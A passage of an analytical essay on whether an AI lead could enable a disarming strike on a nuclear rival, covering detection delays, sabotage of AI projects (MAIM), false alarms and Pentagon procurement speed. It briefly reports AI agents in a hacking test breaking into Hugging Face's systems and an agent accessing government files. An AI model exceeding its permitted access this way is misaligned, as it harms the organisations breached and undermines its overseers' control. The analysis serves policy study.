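But this incident is a weak guide to how quickly a rival state would notice a military programme. The delay runs from the event to when the government heard, so it may include the time somebody took to discover the access, investigate it and decide whom to tell. The Australian government had no particular reason to be looking for this agent, whereas China's intelligence services constantly watch American AI companies with satellites, hackers and informants, so they might notice much sooner. But a state planning a disarming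 strike would work much harder to stay hidden. One incident can't show which of these differences matters more.

The incident is most relevant to hacking, since it involved access to computer files. It makes a delay of two or three months plausible for an intrusion into an ordinary government system, but nuclear command networks have far fewer connections and far more people watching them.

### What a rival could do with the forces it has

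Once leaders believe they are in danger, they can decide quickly. Late in the evening of 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States received a message from the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatening to send troops to the Middle East. About two hours later, it had put its forces around the world on higher alert. In 1962 Kennedy took about five days to choose the blockade of Cuba. The table gives rough times for carrying out such responses.

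| Response | Time to carry out | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Minutes | Blinded sensors or broken communications |
| Moving bombers to other airfields | Hours to a day | Weapons that reach them first |
| Raising the alert | Hours | A surprise attack before the order |
| Driving mobile launchers out of their bases | Hours to days | Sensors that follow vehicles |
| Sending more submarines to sea | Days to weeks | Tracking in the open ocean |
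| Threatening retaliation | Hours to days | A leader who doesn't believe the threat |
| Attacking the AI project | Hours for missiles, months or years for covert hacking without existing access | Spare sites and backup copies |

On 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy announced the blockade, the US Air Force began scattering more than 180 medium bombers to about 30 airfields. A Soviet attack on the bombers' usual bases would have missed many of them. China and Russia could do the same with mobile launchers, and the leading country would then need sensors that could track every launcher.

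Launch on warning takes minutes only for a state that has already built the satellites, radars and command links for it. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War, and China has been adding them. A small nuclear power without these systems cannot adopt launch on warning in a crisis because it would have to build them first.

The other difficulty is that a fast response is hard to sustain. Crews need rest and trucks break down, so a government can't keep every launcher in the forest for three years. It would have to rotate units, keeping perhaps a third dispersed at any time and accepting that the rest were vulnerable. Out of 200 launchers, the leader would still have to find about 67, and its attack would have to be as close to perfect as one on all 200, because a few surviving launchers are enough to retaliate.

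AI would also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and that AI systems could insert false images into a satellite feed. Simple decoys can also deceive an attacker. If a state has 100 mobile launchers and adds 900 cheap but convincing dummies, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit 1,000 vehicles. A leader with better sensors might learn to spot the dummies, and the defender would then have to improve them. The Modern War Institute expects advantages in this contest to be short-lived and hard to measure while they last. An attacker would therefore find it hard to know when it was far enough ahead.

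### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival could also attack the AI project itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. If every state knows this, each has a reason not to make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

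The threats escalate in steps. A government would begin with spying, then move to covert tampering with a rival's models or equipment, and then to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power or cooling. After that would come missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the response comes before the harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney had argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that make nuclear threats work. Hendrycks and Khoja use the Iran comparison to reply that a saboteur needs neither if it stops a project in time.

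Saboteurs would have to know when to act. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, thinks this is far too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that automation increases gradually, so a company could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A foreign government would also struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line. Its threats are supposed to win it the right to inspect the rival's data centres, but those threats only work if it can already monitor the line.

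Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but the uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

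Estimates of the time available also differ. A critic quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja thinks AI research could accelerate out of control within days or weeks once machines took it over, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Evidence about computing limits makes months more plausible than days or weeks, and *AI 2027*, one of the faster projections, takes about nine months. A government could launch missiles at a data centre well within that time, but it may be too short for a cautious government to become certain that it should.

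MIRI's strongest argument is that sabotage may only slow an AI project. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. The games had few players, so they are modest evidence.

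In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to halt its AI programme, because it would lose about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions.

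Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The figures are guesses, and he treats them as largely independent.

Sabotage can matter even when it only delays a project, because the delay adds to R, the leader's research time. If the leader is six months ahead in AI, a six-month delay lets the rival catch up. If the leader needs five years to field undersea sensors and missile defences, the same delay makes little difference unless the rival repeats it. MAIM is therefore strongest as an objection to the version of the argument that depends on a short lead.

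Believing that a rival could suddenly jump ahead also makes an attack more attractive. Pruet and colleagues compare smooth AI progress, where a trailing country loses more by attacking than by waiting, with a sudden jump by one country, where a trailing country may expect to lose everything if it waits and so has a reason to strike early. A government that believes it has time to respond is less likely to start a war, even if the leading country could in fact have beaten it. People who tell governments that a lead of months will be decisive therefore run some risk of provoking an attack.

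Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects hard to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience removes a rival's reason to strike first, but it also removes an option that a trailing rival might be counting on, so it would have to come with convincing restraint.

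### The price of reacting quickly

Fast responses increase the chance of a nuclear war that nobody intended. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not catch every bomber on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968. Both crashes scattered radioactive material, and the Air Force stopped the flights after the second.

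Warning systems also give false alarms. In November 1979 a training programme made American screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and his superiors were not already expecting war that night.

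Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every five years, and officers recognise 99 per cent of them as false. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.2 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent over a decade. If fear of a disarming strike left officers less time to judge, and they recognised only 95 per cent, the chance would rise to 1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a small loss of judgement could matter over several years of high alert.

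A frightened government might change who can launch nuclear weapons as well as when. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that the United States could give more people the authority to launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. States could also build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody regularly tells them not to. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority downwards if an attack cut off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command.

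Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous, because they raise the risk of a launch by accident or by a rogue officer. The measures would still make killing the leadership much less useful to an attacker. AI adds another danger, because a false image or forged order might trigger a system that no longer waits for human approval.

### Checking the Columbia-class example

The claim about years is strongest for slow responses. In their Columbia-class example, Pruet and colleagues suppose that research on undersea sensing goes ten times faster from 2030. The example is easy to check step by step.

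1. Between 2030 and 2040, ten years at ten times the normal pace produce 100 years of progress. In 2040 the field is where it would otherwise have been in 2130.
2. The US Navy expects the last of the twelve submarines to enter service in the early 2040s and each to last about 42 years. The last would therefore retire around 2084.
3. The difference between 2130 and 2084 is 46 years, which Pruet and colleagues round to fifty.

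The arithmetic is right. In 2035, after only 5.4 years, progress would reach the level once expected for 2084. The last submarine would not yet have gone on patrol.

But the answer depends heavily on when the speed-up is assumed to begin and how large it is. If the tenfold pace began in 2035, the field would reach only the 2085 level by 2040, about when the last submarine was due to retire. If AI instead sped up thinking tenfold from 2030 but did not speed up testing, and each made up half of the research, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8. The field would then be at the 2048 level in 2040 and would not reach the 2084 level until about 2060. The Navy would still have a real problem, but it would have decades to modify or replace its submarines.

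The example also compares scientific knowledge with equipment. Building and installing the sensors could take two to four years, even with a great deal of help. A better understanding of the ocean would help designers make submarines harder to find. Sensing has improved for decades without making the ocean transparent, partly because submarines became much quieter too.

At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress in sensing. In the dozen five-year periods since 1960, no navy is publicly known to have found a way to locate all of a rival's submarines, though a breakthrough could still come suddenly. The submarine example gives planners a reason to worry about the 2040s, but we can learn very little from it about what a lead of months would do.

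### Do governments really take years?

Three past responses to a nuclear threat give a better idea of how long a government needs when it is worried.

| Case | Event or start | New force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Hiroshima, August 1945 | First test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| US missile submarines | Sputnik, October 1957 | First patrol, November 1960 | 3 years |
| Chinese missile silos | Construction, 2020 | About 300 silos by around 2022, more than 100 of them probably loaded by 2025 | 2 to 5 years |

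Stalin set up a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, so D was very short. The Soviet Union then spent four years on uranium, reactors and bomb design, although its scientists had started work in 1943 and spies had supplied them with the American design. It tested a bomb at the end of that time, but did not have a force that could survive an American first strike until the 1960s. The United States also built up its arsenal slowly, and had fewer than 50 bombs two years after Hiroshima.

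The American missile submarine programme looks like a faster response to Sputnik than it was, because the Navy had begun it in late 1956, almost a year before the launch. Sputnik only persuaded Washington to hurry. Builders saved a great deal of time by cutting an attack submarine in half during construction and putting a missile section in the middle, and the United States had 41 missile submarines by 1967. The Air Force responded to the Soviet threat more quickly, by keeping bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. It began in October 1957 but didn't reach its target of a third of the bombers until May 1960. So even a response with existing forces can take years if it needs more crews, fuel and runways than a country has.

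China's silos show how fast a large country can build when it already has a missile design. Commercial satellite images showed the first of three new silo fields under construction in 2020, but outside analysts did not publish the discovery until June 2021. By the Pentagon's estimates, China went from somewhat more than 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Nobody outside China knows when its leaders decided on the expansion, so the table leaves out D and probably understates the total.

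These cases support the claim that new forces take years to build, but they suggest three to five years for an emergency programme that builds on earlier work. The Columbia class will have taken about twenty years from early design to first patrol, but it is a peacetime programme and so a poor guide to how fast a government that fears for its survival could move. Still, all three countries began with scientists, factories and designs that many states don't have.

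A clear warning doesn't guarantee an early start either. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most communications. The danger seemed distant, so there was little pressure to move quickly, and the US standards agency took about twenty years to announce a competition to find replacements. Organisations need many more years to adopt them. Pruet and colleagues mention that an adversary can store encrypted messages in the meantime and read them later.

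Together, the evidence suggests the following times for D and A. N is added to these times, and a government would need a different amount of evidence before choosing each response.

| Rival's answer | Evidence the rival would want | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse forces and raise the alert | A suspicion | Hours to days | Hours to weeks |
| Sabotage the AI project | Strong evidence | Weeks to months | Hours if the means are ready, otherwise months or years |
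| Add decoys and better concealment | Some idea of how the new sensors work | Months | 1 to 2 years |
| Build more silos and missiles | A general worry | Months | 2 to 5 years |
| Build a new class of missile submarine | A general worry | Months to years | 3 to 4 years in an emergency, about 20 in peacetime |

The estimate of one to two years for decoys is a judgement. AI-assisted industry could shorten the times in the last three rows, as well as the leader's own build-up. The top row applies only if the leader cannot yet track dispersed forces. If it can, and it kept its sensors secret until the day of the attack, N would be too long for any response in the table to help.

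### Can a deterrent buy time to strengthen itself?

A nuclear arsenal also affects how much time its owner has to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a leading country will probably hold off attacking if it is unsure of destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons. The rival can use the delay to add submarines, decoys or warheads, which makes the leading country unsure again and gives the rival more time. The essay predicts that this will work for China until the burst of new technology from AI slows down, because China has its own AI industry and could apply it to its factories and weapons.

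The process continues only while the rival can strengthen its forces faster than the leader can find ways round them. Suppose the leader needs six years to overcome each improvement and the rival needs four to field the next one, so the rival is always ready two years early. If AI makes both of them three times faster, the leader needs two years and the rival 16 months, so the rival stays ahead. If only the leader gets faster, the rival still needs four years and is exposed for two of them. On these numbers, the rival can keep up as long as its own speed-up is more than two-thirds of the leader's.

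This makes the size of the rival's AI industry very important. Russia has thousands of warheads on several kinds of launcher but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied it with chips and models, its economy and its other weapons would gradually become obsolete, and it would have little except nuclear threats to bargain with. The essay compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat. Smaller nuclear states would be in more trouble because they have fewer warheads and some depend on a larger neighbour, as North Korea does on China for fuel and food. Pruet and colleagues likewise expect that if the important AI capabilities take enormous computing power, perhaps only the United States and China will reach them.

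Lacking AI would not quickly disarm Russia. Its existing warheads would still work, and even in the example the country leading in AI needs two years to overcome each improvement. That country would also have to know that Russia was exposed and be confident enough to risk its own cities on it. Old weapons can deter for a long time when the attacker can't test its plan. The author expects Russia to lose its position eventually, but mainly through economic decline rather than defeat in a war within months.

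A state that expected a rival's AI-driven build-up might act before it happened. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models.

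## Whether the leading country's own government would be just as slow

The leader's government faces many of the same delays as its rival's. A laboratory's discovery becomes military power only after officials have done several things, and G is the time these add to research and fielding. They have to:

1. learn that a company has something of military value;
2. get access to it on terms the company accepts, or take it by law;
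3. find the money;
4. approve the tests and believe the results;
5. put the equipment into units that know how to use it;
6. decide to use it against a nuclear-armed rival.

Nearly every version of the argument puts the United States in the lead, so the American record is the best evidence for G.

### How fast the Pentagon buys things

Replicator was an attempt to buy weapons faster. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who counted only hundreds by the deadline. According to The Washington Times (2025), the exact number is secret. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, also said hundreds had been delivered and suggested that thousands more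 were on contract.

Bureaucracy explains only part of the shortfall. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes drones that were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon chose some that existed only as concepts, and it struggled to find software that could command many kinds of drone at once. These are engineering problems, so they belong under R and F, and better AI might solve them sooner. But less than two months after the launch, the analyst Bill Greenwalt warned Congress that the purchasing system could not meet such a timetable, except in limited cases outside the normal rules.

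A newer programme, Drone Dominance, has bought more but has also run late. By early June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 small attack drones from the winners of its first competition, against a forecast of 30,000, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). One company had shipped its whole order of 2,400 and the other nine had shipped about 560 in total, so about 15 per cent of the drones on order had shipped. Soon afterwards officials put the order at 30,000, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. The missing 10,000 were meant for a winner that had no contract in early June, so the higher figure may include that company. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that in September the department planned to buy about 60,000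 drones from the second competition's winners.

The pace has clearly picked up. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* lists what one new Pentagon office delivered to American forces in the Middle East during 2026: more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones. That is many times what Replicator delivered in two years, although most of it is defensive. A network for tracking submarines would be far harder to buy through the same offices, but a frightened president would give it far higher priority. The drone programmes are therefore a better guide to the usual pace than to the pace in an emergency.

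### Software moves faster

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the project leaders have to show progress every month and that their first demonstrations were due in July. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) also set a target of making the newest commercial AI models available within 30 days of their public release.

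One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, is a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 for a workforce of about three million. It had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and more than 2 million people used it in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Reaching two-thirds of a workforce that size in less than ten months is quick for any large organisation.

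Such tools have saved some users a lot of time. A team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But this is one task, and the figures come from the officer who led the team.

The department still missed its own standard for new models. In December 2025 it announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil early in 2026. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Eight months is a long wait for a chatbot already available to the public when the argument concerns leads of months.

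### Getting access, and then using it

The company with the best model might not agree to the military's terms. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its most advanced models on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon gave it a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and talks collapsed. The article says the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion newsletter hostile to the Pentagon's AI plans, adds that the department had demanded the right to use the products it bought for any lawful purpose. It says the company's efforts to overturn the ban have had mixed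 results.

This dispute shows that a government can lose access to a leading laboratory in peacetime, when neither side thinks a war depends on that access. In an emergency, the government could probably compel the company to cooperate. *AI 2027* imagines the White House planning to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to the leading one. But it is easier to take a company's computers than to make its researchers cooperate, because they can resign.

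Once the military has a model, it still has to fit the model into its work. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process" and much less on the technology. He compared an unprepared military to somebody at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief, says battlefield AI needs clean data, secure places to run, clear legal authority and connections to old equipment not designed for it, and that most programmes get stuck on these requirements. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so the military can't build the models into weapons that might lose their connection in a war.

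Danzig is probably right about armies in general. His point is weaker for a disarming strike, because the leading country would not have to retrain a million soldiers. The unit that dropped the atomic bombs in 1945 had about 1,800 people, who trained separately from the rest of the air force, and it went into action less than eight months after the Army created it. A small, secret force with one task could skip most of the assimilation that slows other forces, if it could do the whole job itself. But a force that had to attack silos, mobile launchers and submarines on the same day would need several services to cooperate.

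Part of this delay may be measurable. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and when that power is available. A country with far more chips than its rival could still be slower to turn them to military research, because the chips belong to dozens of companies that are using them for something else.

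### Washington's response to the summer's incidents

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are a recent measure of how fast the American government responds to something new. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The government took its main steps in late September and early October.

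| Date in 2026 | What Washington did | Days after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Announced a channel with China for AI incidents | 71 |
| 29 September | Signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies | 75 |
| 4 October | Named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" | 80 |

The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and the next exchange was due by November. Trump said top tech firms had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord asks companies for internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also named the Director of National Intelligence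 as "super intelligence" czar (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

Ten or eleven weeks is quick for a government but slow compared with an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, research at the leading company speeds up from 10 times its normal pace to 50 times in about three months. None of the three steps needed a new law or new money from Congress, which would have taken longer. The steps also had other causes, including a summit with China's president, so 71 to 80 days is only a rough measure of how long officials took to react to the hack. Hugging Face had announced the attack publicly. If a company kept a discovery secret, the government could not start reacting until somebody told it.

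The incidents did not make the Pentagon more cautious about adopting AI. Graham reports that in September its chief AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This response suggests that the government is willing to build AI-designed weapons, but it is weak evidence of how the government would use them.

### Whether equal slowness cancels out

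The obvious objection to the military argument is that bureaucracies are slow on both sides. The Cipher Brief makes a version of it, calling a lead of three to six months over China's open models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If both governments are delayed by the same number of years, the delays seem to cancel out.

They do not, as an example shows. Suppose the leader spends one year on research, and then its government takes two years to approve a new force and two more to build it. The rival notices when construction starts, at the end of year three. A new force of its own would also take two years to approve and two to build, but it could disperse its existing forces in weeks. The last column doubles the approval time for both governments.

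| | Approval takes 2 years | Approval takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's new force is ready | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| Rival's new force is ready | Year 7 | Year 11 |
| Rival has dispersed its existing forces | Weeks after year 3 | Weeks after year 5 |

If only a new force could save the rival, equal slowness helps the leader. The rival's approval process starts later, so the longer both governments take, the further behind the rival finishes. If dispersal is enough, the rival is ready almost two years before the leader in both columns, because it hardly uses its bureaucracy, while the leader needs much more from its own. In that case, people who raise the objection are right that the rival is safe, but wrong to credit equal slowness.

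If the rival can protect itself only by copying the leader's weapon a few months later, the delays do cancel out, and only the sixth step, the decision to strike, remains in G.

One government may also be slower than the other. According to a Cipher Brief article, China can put its technology companies to work for its military at once, while the United States has to pass a bill first. Estes warns that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side is better at putting them to use. A slower government would make the leader's problem worse, but the Cipher Brief article has no measurements of Chinese speed, and its most specific example is DeepSeek's part in modernising military health care, not weapons.

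### Going around the bureaucracy

Aschenbrenner expects the government to stop relying on ordinary procurement. In Situational Awareness, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build advanced AI, on the model of the Manhattan Project. The leading laboratories would join it, perhaps as contractors, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He expects visible leaps in capability to alert the American and Chinese governments to the stakes, and he thinks China would then make extraordinary efforts to compete.

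Governments have sometimes got quick results by going around their own rules. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, and the CIA paid for it from a secret fund. The plane flew the following August and was photographing the Soviet Union by July 1956, less than 20 months after the decision. In 2020 the American government announced its programme to speed up Covid vaccines in May, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, although the companies had finished their designs before the programme began.

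The Manhattan Project is a more mixed example. President Roosevelt received the scientists' warning about an atomic bomb in October 1939, but the Army did not take over the work until the summer of 1942. The first test came in July 1945. The government took nearly as long to commit to the crash programme as the programme took to produce a bomb, and the country was already at war for the last part of that delay. A faster way to build weapons starts to save time only after leaders decide to use it.

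Gathering scientists in a secret project can also alert the rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If several hundred well-known AI researchers disappeared from public view, Chinese intelligence would probably notice within weeks. The project would shorten G, but the rival could also begin to respond sooner.

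The Pentagon's latest attempt to move faster will take a year to set up. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command is due by October 2027. In the interim, Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command on his own authority, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and its special purchasing powers may need a new law. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that a separate study of future warfare is due in January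 2027.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the delay could be longer, because the leader might have to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, perhaps by six months, to make sure its AI systems are safe. This would use up a lead of "mere months" before the leader had built anything. He concedes that a country only two months ahead would almost certainly race on without checking its systems, so in his account a short lead leaves no time to make the technology reliable.

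The table gives rough times for the first five steps. They are judgements from the cases above.

| Step | Treated as an emergency | At the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the discovery | Days, if officials already work inside the company | Months |
| Get access | Weeks | Six months or more |
| Find the money | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Approve tests and accept results | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 2 years |
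| Put equipment into trained units | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 3 years |

Much of this can overlap with research and production, so the first five steps would add perhaps three to six months in an emergency and two to four years at the usual pace. The emergency figure assumes that the president believes from the start that the discovery is real. The government's delay matters most for hacking, where F is only days or weeks, because it could be longer than everything that comes after the research.

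### Davidson's cheap private army

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper with Eth on automating AI research, sees a different danger in the government's slowness. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, he argues that it could let a small group inside the leading country overpower the official military. His argument has four steps.

1. An intelligence explosion makes technology advance 30 times faster than it has recently.
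2. If the military takes three years to buy anything, its new equipment is effectively 100 years out of date (30 times 3 is 90, which he rounds up).
3. The American military spends about $1 trillion a year, but a force with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced might beat it with a hundredth of the money, or $10 billion.
4. A company, or a faction in government that ignored the purchasing rules, could therefore overmatch the whole conventional military. No legitimate body would do so first, because only the slow military has the authority to buy weapons.

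The first step assumes a higher speed than even optimists usually expect for technology in general, where estimates cluster around 10 times the usual pace. Even at that pace, a three-year delay means equipment 30 years out of date, which is still about the gap between the coalition and Iraq in 1991.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct, but the step leaves out the time the group itself needs to turn designs into working weapons. The technological gap depends on how much faster the group does this than the military. The table shows that gap, in years of ordinary progress, if the military takes three years.

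| Speed of progress | Group needs no time | Group needs 1 year | Group needs 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 90 years | 60 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |

The table also assumes that the fast pace has already lasted three years. In the first months of an acceleration, the military's equipment would be only slightly out of date.

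The spending ratio in the third step is the weakest part, because Davidson asserts it without deriving it. The coalition's victory in the Gulf War can't show that technology makes up for spending a hundredth as much, because the coalition had far more money than Iraq as well as better technology. If both sides buy units at the same price, the group has one unit for every hundred on the other side. If the units fight one at a time, each of the group's must be 100 times as effective to match the other side. If every unit can fire at every enemy, each must be 10,000 times as effective, because a force's strength then grows with the square of its numbers, a rule the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916.

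More advanced weapons have also tended to cost more. A P-51 Mustang, one of the best fighters of 1945, cost about $50,000, or close to $1 million in today's money. An F-35 costs nearly 100 times as much. For $10 billion the group could buy about 100 F-35s, and for $1 trillion the official military could buy about a million Mustangs. The F-35s would win nearly every fight, but each usually carries four missiles when configured for stealth, so together they could fire about 400 before landing to reload. So even an 80-year lead in technology might not win a war against a military with 100 times the budget.

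Two comparisons are more favourable to Davidson's argument. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the United States spent roughly $300 billion on the whole war, so less than a hundredth of the money produced the most powerful weapon. The Pentagon hopes to pay $3,000 to $5,000 for each of its small attack drones, and at those prices $10 billion would buy two to three million. So a ratio of 1 to 100 is possible if faster progress produces something like the bomb, or if the weapons are cheap and the other side has no defence against them. But this depends on which weapon the group finds, which the length of its lead does not determine. One year's budget is also the wrong comparison, since the military can fight with everything it has bought over several decades.

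The fourth step depends on secrecy. A domestic group faces a government with police, courts and the power to cut off the group's electricity. If officials found the weapons before they were ready, they could arrest the people responsible within days, so the group would have to make and test a new kind of army without anyone reporting it. A robotics company with large factories might hide some of this in its ordinary production. A group of officials who already controlled the police would have an easier time.

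Even if every step held, the result would be a seizure of power at home, which is a serious danger but a different one. The group could beat its own country's tanks and aircraft without being able to find a single Russian submarine. For the argument about nuclear-armed states, the useful part of Davidson's reasoning is that a delay of fixed length means missing more progress as technology speeds up. At 30 times the usual pace, technology advances as much during a month of paperwork as it usually would in two and a half years.

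Davidson would speed up military purchasing during an intelligence explosion, probably by automating it, or delay rapid progress until purchasing was fast and safe. He also wants better monitoring for secret weapons work. He admits that speeding up purchasing this way goes against the instincts of many people who worry about AI safety, because it gives AI a larger role in the military. Faster purchasing would also lower G, making it harder to build a private army but easier for the United States to carry out a disarming strike.

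### Whether leaders would order the attack

The sixth step has no set length. An American president can order a nuclear launch within minutes, but no government has tried to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's whole arsenal, even when its advisers thought an attempt might succeed.

The closest American case after the early years of monopoly came in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, helped draw up a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces and thought it had a fair chance of working. But if a few Soviet weapons survived, millions of Americans could die. Some of President Kennedy's other advisers were appalled, and Kennedy never ordered the attack. In 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first nuclear test, when China had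 no bomb to retaliate with, but President Johnson's advisers decided against it.

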